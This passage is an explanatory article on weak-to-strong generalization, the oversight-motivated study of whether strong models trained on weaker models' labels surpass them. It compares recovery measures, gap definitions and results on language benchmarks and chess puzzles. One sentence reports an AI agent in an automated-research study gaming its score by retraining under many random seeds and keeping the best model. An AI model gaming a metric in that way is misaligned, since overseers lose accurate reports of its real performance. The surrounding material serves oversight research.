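# How weak-to-strong gains vary with the capability gap between supervisor and student

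## The experiment and the ways to measure the gap

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model learns a task from a less capable model's answers, mistakes included, and becomes better at the task than that model. The less capable model is called the supervisor, and the more capable one is called the student. Researchers have found that the student's gain increases with the capability gap between the two in some settings and decreases in others.

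AI safety researchers care about the effect because developers rely on human feedback to steer their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives much the same example and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

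People in that position would be weak supervisors of a stronger system. Nobody can run the experiment directly, because a task that people cannot evaluate has no answer key to mark the student against. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human, a large model takes the place of the superhuman system, and the task has known answers. The analogy is imperfect. For example, a future model may be far better at imitating people than a large model is at imitating a small one. But it works with any two models and almost any task, so researchers can vary the capability gap between supervisor and student and observe the effect.

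The OpenAI team found that recovery rose with student size on language benchmarks, fell on chess puzzles and stayed low on preference data. Differences between the tasks presumably explain some of this. But "gap" and "gain" can each be defined in several ways, and changing the definition can reverse a trend.

### Three models, three scores

The experiment starts with two pretrained models, which have learned to predict text from a large corpus but have not yet been adapted to the task. Researchers finetune the smaller model, called the supervisor, by training it further on examples of the task with correct labels. The supervisor then predicts labels for new examples, and these predictions are the weak labels.

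The supervisor has to label examples it wasn't trained on, because its answers to questions it has already seen with solutions would contain unnaturally few errors. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, finetuned the supervisor on the first half and had it label the second. They kept related items, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half. These weak labels are "soft", meaning the supervisor gives a probability for each answer instead of a yes or no. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for it to label, and 5,000 to test the models.

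Next, the researchers finetune the larger model on the weak labels to produce the student. If they use the ordinary training loss, with no correction for the supervisor's errors, the procedure is called naive finetuning. Finally, they finetune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model can do the task with error-free supervision. The researchers score all three models on the same test against correct answers.

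It is not obvious that the student should beat the supervisor, because naive finetuning rewards it for reproducing the weak labels. A perfect imitator would reproduce the errors too and score exactly what the supervisor scores. Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong pretrained model would already have a good internal grasp of the task, so that the weak labels would only need to show it which task to do. EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with openly available models, offers a Bayesian explanation. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior towards the truth. On this account, the student improves on its supervisor only while it is still somewhat bad at reproducing the weak labels it is trained on.

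Wen, Qiu and colleagues still use this design in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where AI agents try to improve weak-to-strong training. The supervisor is a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student is a Qwen base model with 4 billion. They chose this pair because the performance gap was substantial, the small model did better than random guessing, and both models were small enough to train in under two hours. The first two conditions matter for measurement, because a supervisor that guesses at random teaches the student nothing, and the way scores are calculated makes them uninterpretable when the two models perform too similarly.

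### Recovery and raw gain

Write s for the supervisor's score, t for the score of the student after training on weak labels, and c for the strong ceiling. The two usual measures of success are

raw gain = t − s

performance gap recovered (PGR) = (t − s) / (c − s)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Raw gain is PGR multiplied by the distance c − s, so the two measures have the same sign for any single pair as long as the ceiling is above the supervisor. But because c − s changes from pair to pair, one measure can rise across a series of pairs while the other falls.

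Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, its student 70% and the ceiling is 80%. The raw gain is 10 points and the PGR is 10/20, or 0.50. Suppose a larger student with a ceiling of 90% reaches 72% under the same supervisor. The raw gain rises to 12 points, but the PGR falls to 12/30, or 0.40. The larger student would need to reach 75% to keep the PGR at 0.50.

Whether the wider gap helped depends on the measure. For someone who wants the most accurate model, it did, because accuracy rose from 70% to 72%. Someone worried about oversight might look instead at the shortfall from the ceiling, which grew from 10 points to 18, so supervision now leaves more of the model's ability unused. Both readings are correct, and a paper that reports only one of the two numbers gives only part of the answer.

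Some papers use other baselines. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures the student's improvement over its own accuracy before finetuning, rather than over the supervisor's accuracy. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds an "outperforming ratio", which compares the weakly trained student with a copy of the same model finetuned on the small set of correct labels available. If that copy does better, weak-to-strong training was not worth doing, even if PGR is high. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a class of linear students that beating the supervisor does not imply matching the student trained on clean labels, or vice versa. The converse fails because a student trained on clean labels can itself be worse than the supervisor if it cannot represent the task.

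The choice of score matters less than the choice of baseline, but it can still affect PGR. Counting right answers or wrong ones gives the same PGR, because any constant or multiplier applied to all three scores cancels out of the fraction, but a nonlinear change to the scores can change PGR. EleutherAI scored its models by ROC AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one), whereas Burns and colleagues used accuracy, and the two measures need not give the same PGR for the same models. EleutherAI also had to drop four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left almost no gap to recover and made the ratio meaningless.

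### What counts as the gap

Burns and colleagues measured the gap in orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into each model before anyone adapted it to a task. Their models, all from the GPT-4 family, spanned seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten million. Compute is a good measure of the gap here because the models shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset.

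Few researchers have such a series, and many count parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead. EleutherAI gives a rough conversion to compute. Compute grows with parameters times training tokens (word fragments), so if developers increase tokens in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. EleutherAI paired Qwen1.5 at 0.5 billion parameters with Llama 3 at 8 billion. By this rule, that ratio of 16 is a factor of 256 in compute, or about 2.4 orders of magnitude.

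The rule is only as good as its proportionality assumption, which fails easily. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, pretrained models of four sizes on six different amounts of text, so that size and training vary separately. Their 0.7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens is weaker than their 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion by a factor of 2.4 in parameter count, but stronger by a factor of about 2.5 in compute. The small model is slightly worse in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, at 12.5 against 12.2. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the two tie at 40.1% accuracy. Whether this pair would count as weak-to-strong depends on the measure chosen, and Lu and Liu themselves note that one relationship can be weak-to-strong in one dimension and strong-to-weak in another.

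Across model families parameter counts are worse still. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, tested four pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The models are old and small by now, so the numbers are useful as arithmetic and not as a guide to current systems. These are the results for naive finetuning, with accuracies in percent:

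| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Strong ceiling | Raw gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | 40.4 | 44.4 | 50.9 | 4.0 | 0.39 |
| Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | 40.4 | 50.9 | 59.4 | 10.5 | 0.55 |
| Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | 40.4 | 44.8 | 60.9 | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | 57.9 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 0.9 | 0.31 |

Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B have about the same number of parameters, so the second row has almost no gap by that measure. Yet Mistral-7B's ceiling is 19 points above its supervisor, and it gained more than the student in any other row. Llama2-13B is the largest of the three students but has the lowest ceiling. Plotting gain against parameters here would give a line that slopes the wrong way, for reasons unrelated to weak supervision. Size is a much safer proxy for capability within a single model series, and *How to Mitigate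 Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it only there.

The gap can also be measured without proxies, by comparing scores on the task itself, but the result depends on when the student is tested. Supervisors in these experiments have usually been trained on the task, while students have not been before the experiment begins. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* used supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and students with 7 to 9 billion. Averaged over 12 pairs and 15 language tasks, the finetuned supervisors scored 79.2% and the untrained students 75.1%, a gap of minus 4.1 points. The students reached 82.5% after training on weak labels and 86.3% after training on correct labels. Using the students' score after training on correct labels, the gap is plus 7.1 points.

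The size of the gain in those figures also depends heavily on the baseline. After weak-to-strong training, the students scored 7.4 points above their own starting point but only 3.3 points above their supervisors, which gives a PGR of about 0.46 on the averaged scores.

Shi and colleagues address the reversal by using "weak" and "strong" to refer to a model's latent potential. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct may well outscore the 70-billion-parameter base model before that model is finetuned, but will still score lower than it afterward. This definition seems right, but it means that the student's score before training measures how much of its ability it already shows, rather than its strength.

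If latent potential is what matters, the natural measure is the distance from the supervisor to the strong ceiling, since the ceiling is meant to measure that potential on the task. But this distance is also the denominator of PGR, so a plot of PGR against it has the same quantity on both axes. If a ceiling run scores too high by chance, the distance goes up and PGR goes down, and a set of such errors looks like evidence that wide gaps hurt. Raw gain is biased the other way, because a supervisor that scores too low by chance increases both the distance and the gain.

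A student can also score above the ceiling, which is only the score of one model after one kind of training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses people prefer, and tests them both on the kind of data they trained on and on data from other sources. On familiar data, the students that came closest to the ceiling scored on average 0.11 points above it. On unfamiliar data, the same students fell 5.45 points short of a ceiling model trained on correct labels from the new source, but a strong model trained on correct labels from the old source also fell 5.22 points short. With that strong model as the ceiling, the students' gap would have been about a quarter of a point, so nearly all of the shortfall came from changing datasets rather than from weak supervision.

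Any measure built on the supervisor's score has a more basic problem. Li and Cai show that two supervisors with the same average error can leave the student with quite different errors. Their students are linear and absorb only the parts of the supervisor's error that they can represent. In their example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The same numbers could arise with a single supervisor if the student's own unavoidable error is 2 and the supervisor's error has a large component of 4 and a small one of 1. A student that can represent only the small component ends at 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than its supervisor. A student that can represent only the large one ends at 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse. The supervisor's score is 5 in both cases because it leaves out, among other things, how far the two models'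 errors overlap. Some researchers use that overlap as a separate measure of the difference between models.

### Near-peers and noise

When supervisor and student are close in ability, PGR becomes very sensitive to chance. With a supervisor at 78%, a student at 79% and a ceiling at 80%, the PGR is 0.50, as in the first worked example. If the student's score is one point too high or too low, the PGR becomes 1 or 0. Measuring the supervisor at 77% instead would make the PGR 0.67, and measuring the ceiling at 81% would make it 0.33. In the first example, where the supervisor was 20 points below the ceiling, a one-point error in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.05.

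An error in the student's score becomes an error in PGR when divided by c − s. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 for a student with a ceiling of 0.898, and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. Those figures imply that the supervisor was about 21 points below the ceiling. Dividing the 0.9-point spread in accuracy by 21 points gives the reported spread of 0.04 in PGR. If the supervisor and student had been near-peers, with the supervisor only two points below the ceiling, the same 0.9 points would have produced a spread of ± 0.45.

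Adding test questions reduces the error in PGR only slowly. On 5,000 questions, the size of the OpenAI chess test, an accuracy near 79% has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, which is 0.3 in PGR for the near-peers. On 500 questions, which Shi and colleagues used for the MATH benchmark, it is 1.8 points, or 0.9 in PGR. Reducing the standard error of the PGR to 0.05 would take about 166,000 questions, even if the supervisor's score and the ceiling were known exactly. These estimates are a little high because all three models take the same test, so some of their sampling errors cancel. But results also vary with the random seed used in training, and adding test questions doesn't reduce that variation.

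Guo and Yang's results include near-peers of this kind. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the Mistral-7B supervisor scored 11.6%, the Llama3-8B student scored 9.2% and the ceiling was 12.6%. The student finished 2.4 points below its supervisor, giving a PGR of −2.43. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, the same supervisor scored 89.4%, above the ceiling of 89.1%, and Guo and Yang rightly declare the PGR invalid. The formula would have given a PGR of about +9 even though the student fell to 86.6%, because the numerator and the denominator are both negative.

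Large positive PGR values need similar care. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, Shi and colleagues report that filtering and rewriting the weak labels raised PGR from 0.07 to 1.21, as accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%. The 6.3-point improvement is useful, but it looks enormous as a PGR because the supervisor was only about 5.6 points below the ceiling.

A single extreme PGR can distort the mean across datasets. Three datasets with a PGR of 0.5 and one with −2.4 have a mean of −0.23 and a median of 0.5. Burns and colleagues take the median across their language tasks, which is safer. But luck no longer averages out once someone optimises PGR. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit answers for scoring without limit, and in an extreme case an agent trained models under many random seeds, kept the best-scoring one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the loop.

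PGR is least reliable where the gap between supervisor and student is smallest. If a curve of PGR against the gap changes sharply there, the change should get little weight unless the raw scores move as well.

### Which of the two models moves

A gap between two models can widen because the student gets stronger or because the supervisor gets weaker. These are different experiments.

In most of the OpenAI curves, the supervisor is fixed and the student gets larger. This design is the closest to the motivating worry, in which human ability stays roughly the same while models improve, and it shows what the same oversight achieves on more capable models. Its main confound is that the ceiling rises with the student. If the raw gain stays at 10 points over a supervisor at 60%, PGR falls from 0.50 to 0.33 as the ceiling goes from 80% to 90%. A larger student also knows more about the task before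 the experiment starts, so a rise in its final score may have little to do with the weak labels. The first three rows of the MMLU table use this design, with one supervisor and three students. As the ceiling rises from 50.9% to 59.4% to 60.9%, PGR goes up and then falls sharply. Three students from different model families are too few to establish a trend, which is why a series with one architecture throughout, like OpenAI's, is useful.

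Researchers can instead hold the student fixed and strengthen the supervisor. Lu and Liu did this in one of their pretraining experiments, with a single 1.7-billion-parameter student and 24 different teachers. This design addresses the practical question of how much better a given model would turn out if its labels came from a more capable supervisor. The scores are easy to compare because the ceiling stays the same. But a supervisor closer to the student is also more accurate, so the design can't separate the effect of a narrower gap from the effect of cleaner labels.

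The last two rows of the MMLU table show that the measures can disagree. When Mistral-7B replaced Llama2-7B as the supervisor of Llama3-8B, the student's final score rose from 44.8% to 58.8% and PGR rose from 0.22 to 0.31, but the raw gain fell from 4.4 points to 0.9. That fall was almost inevitable because the ceiling was only about three points above Mistral-7B's own score. The small gap also makes the PGR of 0.31 imprecise. Choosing a supervisor by raw gain alone would favor the weaker one, whose student scored 14 points lower.

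Moving the supervisor and student together answers a third question, which is whether a step of a given size works as well between two strong models as between two weak ones. Bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one, works only if the steps between the stronger models also work. It is hard to keep the step constant, though. In Lu and Liu's models at 50 billion training tokens, going from 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters raised average benchmark accuracy by 3.0 points, from 39.9% to 42.9%. Going from 3.8 to 8.0 billion, nearly the same ratio, raised it by 0.8 points. If recovery changed along a series of models like these, the cause could be either the models' greater strength or the smaller gap between their scores.

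On a logarithmic scale, the gap is the student's level minus the supervisor's, so no experiment can vary the gap while holding both levels fixed. A full grid, which pairs every supervisor with every student, at least shows the effect of changing each model separately. On the OpenAI language benchmarks, PGR rose when the student grew, which widens the gap, and also when the supervisor grew, which narrows it. In data like these, whether a larger gap helps depends on which model changes.

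The amount of training is another confound, whether the experiment varies the supervisor or the student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained larger students to match a smaller teacher's next-token probabilities on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. The student beat its teacher only when the data was limited, and with enough tokens it got worse again until it matched the teacher. This is expected if the student can represent everything the teacher does. Burns and colleagues make the same point about naive finetuning, where unlimited weak labels should drive PGR to zero. In their preference experiments, students typically kept improving throughout training when the gap was small, but when it was large they often improved at first and then declined well before the end of a single pass through the data. If every pair trains for the same number of steps, wide-gap students may therefore be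 tested long after their peak and narrow-gap students before theirs.

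## Language benchmarks: recovery rises with student size

The best evidence that a wider gap can help comes from the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used in 2023. They cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and a few other subjects. The team turned every dataset into a yes-or-no task. They split each multiple-choice question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model judges whether that answer is correct. They also balanced the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

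To make a language model answer in this form, they replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a small classifier with two outputs. They then trained for up to two passes through the data. To limit overfitting to the supervisor's errors, they stopped early based on accuracy on held-out weak labels, without using correct labels.

### Larger students and larger supervisors

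With naive finetuning, students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing. The median PGR across datasets rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students. It stayed above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute.

A rising PGR is hard to achieve, because it means that the larger students' gains over the same supervisor grew by a larger proportion than the gap between that supervisor and the students' ceilings.

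PGR also rose with the size of the supervisor, so a student with 100 times its supervisor's compute should recover more of the gap when both models are large than when both are small. The result is therefore better described as recovery rising with model size than as recovery rising with the gap, although when the supervisor is fixed, a larger student also means a larger gap.

Results on individual datasets vary a lot around the median. On some datasets, larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels, so the ceiling fell with model size. Training only a linear classifier on the frozen models' internal activations, instead of finetuning whole models, gave much the same overall pattern.

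### The confidence loss

To weaken the incentive to copy wrong labels, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. For a yes-or-no item x, let f(x) be the probability that the student gives to "yes" and w(x) the probability in the weak label. Let h(x) be the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold, and to 0 otherwise. The confidence loss is

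L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x))

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this is naive finetuning. The team chose the threshold afresh for each batch so that exactly half of the predictions rounded to 1, which builds in the knowledge that half of the candidate answers are correct. This balancing made little difference for most pairs and datasets but a significant one in a few, and it is only practical for tasks with a small number of possible answers.

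The two terms combine into a single target, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · h(x), where w(x) is the weak label and h(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.7, which rounds to 1. Naive finetuning pulls the student down towards 0.2. With α = 0.5 the target is 0.6, still a "yes", and with α = 0.75 it is 0.8, so training makes the student more confident than it was. Once α reaches 0.5, no weak label can move the target to the opposite side of one-half from the student's rounded guess. The team raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, and the weak labels have most of their influence then.

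This arithmetic suggests why the loss's benefit should depend on the capability gap. The loss largely replaces the supervisor's labels with the student's early predictions, which helps only if those predictions are more accurate than the labels. They probably are when the student is much more capable than the supervisor, but when the two are close in capability, the loss may just reinforce the student's own mistakes.

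The results fit that account. The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students, but far better for large capability gaps. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many individual datasets, the student recovered almost the whole performance gap.

The team let the weight α rise to 0.75 for the largest students but only to 0.5 for the rest, so some of the improvement at the widest gap may come from the heavier weight. But they tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, not on the full GPT-4 model, so the jump at the largest student size is unlikely to come from tuning on GPT-4 itself.

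The 25% figure also seems to contradict the paper's main result, that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when naively finetuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The two figures most likely refer to different supervisors. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and EleutherAI assumes about 2 trillion for GPT-4. By EleutherAI's rule that compute grows with the square of the parameter count, GPT-2 used a little over six orders of magnitude less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI's range spans seven orders of magnitude, so its smallest supervisor could be weaker than GPT-2. PGR rises with supervisor size, so 25% for the smallest supervisor and about half for a GPT-2-level one would fit the trend.

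Burns and colleagues give the same figure, "nearly 80%", for the confidence loss in both cases. That could be right if the loss makes the supervisor's size matter much less, but they don't connect the figures, so this is a guess. The number to use for the effect of the gap is 25%, because it comes from the widest gap.

### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

PGR rose as students grew, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives, including wrong ones. To gauge how much students imitated their supervisors, Burns and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same answer to a test question. After naive finetuning, agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. But agreement fell as students grew, and the fall was especially clear on questions the supervisor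 got wrong.

On a task with two possible answers, there is an exact relation between agreement and gain. Let s be the supervisor's accuracy and t the student's. Let a be the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student repeats, and b the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. A student that rejects a wrong answer has automatically found the right one, so

t − s = (1 − s)(1 − b) − s(1 − a)

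The first term is the share of questions where the student corrects the supervisor's mistake, and the second is the share where the student gets wrong what the supervisor got right. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and the student repeats 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 70% of its mistakes, the gain is 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 points. If a larger student repeats only 50% of the mistakes, the gain is 15 − 3.5 = 11.5 points.

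Larger students' lower agreement with the supervisor's mistakes is partly another way of describing their higher scores, so it can't count as an independent explanation of them. The lower agreement is still surprising, because training rewarded larger students for imitating the supervisor just as it rewarded smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. The confidence loss reduced agreement further, mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor.

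An experiment that made copying the supervisor trivial gives better evidence that imitation matters. The team added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's label and asked the model what it thought. The labels were as accurate as before, but the student could now reproduce them by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under naive finetuning. It fell from around 0.8 to 0.046 under the confidence loss, though several tasks still showed a worthwhile gain.

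A simpler experiment used linear classifiers on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The supervisor saw only some of the features that a language model had extracted from each question. The student saw all of them, so it could in principle reproduce the supervisor's predictions perfectly, and its accuracy was barely higher than the supervisor's. The team then trained the student on correct labels after randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student scored far above the accuracy of its labels, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn.

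These experiments suggest that the language result depended on small models' errors being hard for large models to learn. Declining agreement isn't enough to make PGR rise, since agreement also fell with student size on the chess puzzles, where PGR went down. A chess position usually offers many legal moves, so a student that rejects the supervisor's move can easily choose another bad one.

### How much the students already knew

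Larger students may also have done better because they needed less help. Burns and colleagues compared finetuning with prompting on seven of the language tasks. Prompting gives the model an instruction with either no examples or five, and leaves its weights unchanged. It did poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest, prompting with five correctly labelled examples became competitive with finetuning on many tasks, so thousands of labels were hardly needed to teach those tasks.

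Prompts with five examples labeled by the weak supervisor did worse than prompts with correct labels, but improved when the supervisor was stronger. Small students gained little from them. The largest students did at least as well with these prompts as after naive finetuning on weak labels, though finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

This suggests that the rise in PGR partly reflects how familiar the tasks are to a large model. The team acknowledges that questions like those in SciQ very probably appeared in some form in the pretraining data, which may make the answers unusually easy to elicit. A student that has already learned the task well can still perform well when many of its labels are wrong.

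Another result on the same kind of task supports this reading. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on a model's activations averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on correct labels. If the model was first finetuned on weak labels, a linear classifier trained with correct labels reached 78%. Finetuning on the weak labels, despite their errors, had made the right answers easier to extract from the model's activations.

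*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) includes a control that suggests how little weak labels can add. The supervisor was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the supervisor scored 54.0% and the ceiling was 59.4%. A student trained only on the correctly labelled half of the data, the same half used to train the supervisor, reached 56.0%, and adding the weakly labelled half raised this to 56.7%. On a set of multiple-choice maths questions, the student scored 62.9% with or without the weak labels. On QuaRTz, which tests reasoning about qualitative relationships, they added 1.5 points. Most of the student's lead over its supervisor would therefore have existed without weak supervision, but the two models are close in size, so the result is little evidence about wide gaps.

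Recovery is lower on harder tasks. For their experiments with AI agents, Wen and colleagues built three yes-or-no tests, on chat preferences, checking mathematical answers and checking code, and made sure that models could not solve them by recalling pretraining data. Most of the baseline methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2. Task difficulty may not fully explain the low recovery, since the models differ from OpenAI's and some of the test questions came from unfamiliar sources.

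### Does the rise hold in open models?

EleutherAI repeated the OpenAI experiment on the same 22 datasets and a few others, with Qwen1.5 at 0.5 billion parameters supervising Llama 3 at 8 billion. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left a gap to recover. EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default instead of strictly naive finetuning, but the loss made little difference.

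The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each method were equally likely to win, a result at least this good would occur about once in 75 attempts. Tests that account for the size of each difference gave much weaker evidence of a benefit, with p-values of 0.135 for the mean effect and 0.079 for the median, presumably because many of the wins were small and some of the defeats were larger. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a benefit on a typical dataset was weak. It also estimated where its pair of models would fall on OpenAI's curves, and found that the loss had little effect there either. The replication therefore agrees with the original at the gap it tested, but it did not cover the wide gaps where the original reported a dramatic improvement.

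In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) varied the gap by training one student, Qwen-14B, under two supervisors. GPT-2 scored 23 to 29 points below the student's ceiling, and Qwen-1.8B scored about 10 points below it. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests commonsense reading comprehension.

| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Strong ceiling | PGR, naive finetuning | PGR, confidence loss |
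|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 93.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 93.4 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 89.9 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 89.9 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 89.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The confidence loss does not consistently become more useful here as the gap widens. On SciQ it helped equally under both supervisors. On BoolQ it helped under the closer supervisor, but under GPT-2 it left the student worse than its supervisor. Only on CosmosQA did it help more under the weaker supervisor, as in OpenAI's results, and the difference was slight. Three datasets and one student can't overturn a median over 22 tasks, and Qwen-14B is a much weaker student than GPT-4, so its early predictions on BoolQ may not have been reliable enough. Still, the BoolQ result shows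 that the confidence loss does not always raise recovery from 25% to 80% when the gap is wide.

Both trends in model size also appear in alignment training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which covers models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, reports larger improvements for a 7-billion-parameter student when the weak model was closer to it in size. Improvements were also larger when a 3-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 3-billion-parameter one, although the size ratios are similar. The paper measures improvements in alignment scores rather than PGR, so its results don't show how much of the available gap each student closed.

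Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran the best open test of the rise in recovery with student size in *Trust Functions*. They trained students of several sizes under a fixed supervisor and averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice benchmarks, three of which (SciQ, OpenBookQA and Social IQa) were also among OpenAI's 22. Their main measure of recovery uses the untrained student as its baseline, so the PGR values below come from applying the usual formula to their scores for naive finetuning. The last column shows the PGR each student would get with no training.

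| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's score | Untrained student | Student after weak labels | Strong ceiling | Raw gain | PGR | PGR with no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 21.4 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 25.9 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | 52.6 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 31.2 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
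| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 33.4 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 26.2 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 31.6 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Raw gain rises with student size in both the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families, as it did in OpenAI's experiments. But performance gap recovered (PGR) is flat for Qwen3 and slightly lower for the larger OLMo2 student.

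Most of the raw gain does not come from training on the weak labels, because the students were already 16 to 31 points ahead of their supervisors before this training. Training on weak labels added between 5 and 7 points for every Qwen3 student, and the gain hardly changed from 4 billion parameters upward. For OLMo2, it added 4.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.9 at 13 billion, where correct labels would have added 7.4. Recovery for OLMo2 therefore falls from 48% to 12% by the measure Uzunoğlu and colleagues prefer, while PGR falls by 0.02.

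Even the few points that training added may not all reflect better judgment. The Qwen3-0.6B supervisor's score rose from 52.6% to 59.2% just from training on its own labels. Some of that improvement probably comes from getting used to the question format, and students of any size could benefit in the same way.

Errors in the labels did hold the OLMo2 students back. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each answer was correct, and kept only the highest-scoring answers. Trained on these labels, OLMo2-13B reached 80.9%, almost its ceiling, and OLMo2-7B reached 73.7%. When labels were chosen by the supervisor's stated probabilities instead, OLMo2-13B reached only 75.1%. Unlike the confidence loss, the network has to be trained on correct labels from another benchmark. But with the labels it selected, all the students came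 within a point of their ceilings, across a wide range of gaps.

These results cover too little of the OpenAI trend's range to refute it. The largest Qwen3 student has eight times the parameters of the smallest, a difference of less than two orders of magnitude in compute by EleutherAI's rule, and a PGR that starts at 0.96 has almost no room to rise. Without finetuning, most models in the OpenAI series did poorly on the tasks and only the largest did well, whereas the smallest Qwen3 student already scored 69%. PGR may rise with student size until students can do a task well without finetuning, then level off, in which case the 2023 curves would show the rise and the 2026 sweep the plateau.

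## Chess puzzles: recovery falls as the student grows

On chess puzzles, OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend to the language benchmarks: for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew.

The puzzles come from the website Lichess. Each has a position and a sequence of best moves, but Burns and colleagues asked the models only for the first move. The prompt lists the moves that led to the position, in standard chess notation, and the model has to continue with the best move. The models had seen many games in this notation during pretraining, all between players rated at least 1800 on the Elo scale of playing strength, but the players in those games often didn't make the best move.

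Chess puzzles differ from the language benchmarks in ways that could affect recovery. The model has to write an answer instead of judging one, so guessing scores close to zero instead of 50%, and rejecting a wrong move doesn't reveal the right one. The weak label is only the supervisor's most likely move, so the student can't see how unsure the supervisor was. Training was also longer than on the language tasks, with five passes through the data and no early stopping.

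Small models are very poor at solving chess puzzles. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' own experiments, a Qwen3 supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters scored 6.9% after training on 10,000 solved puzzles.

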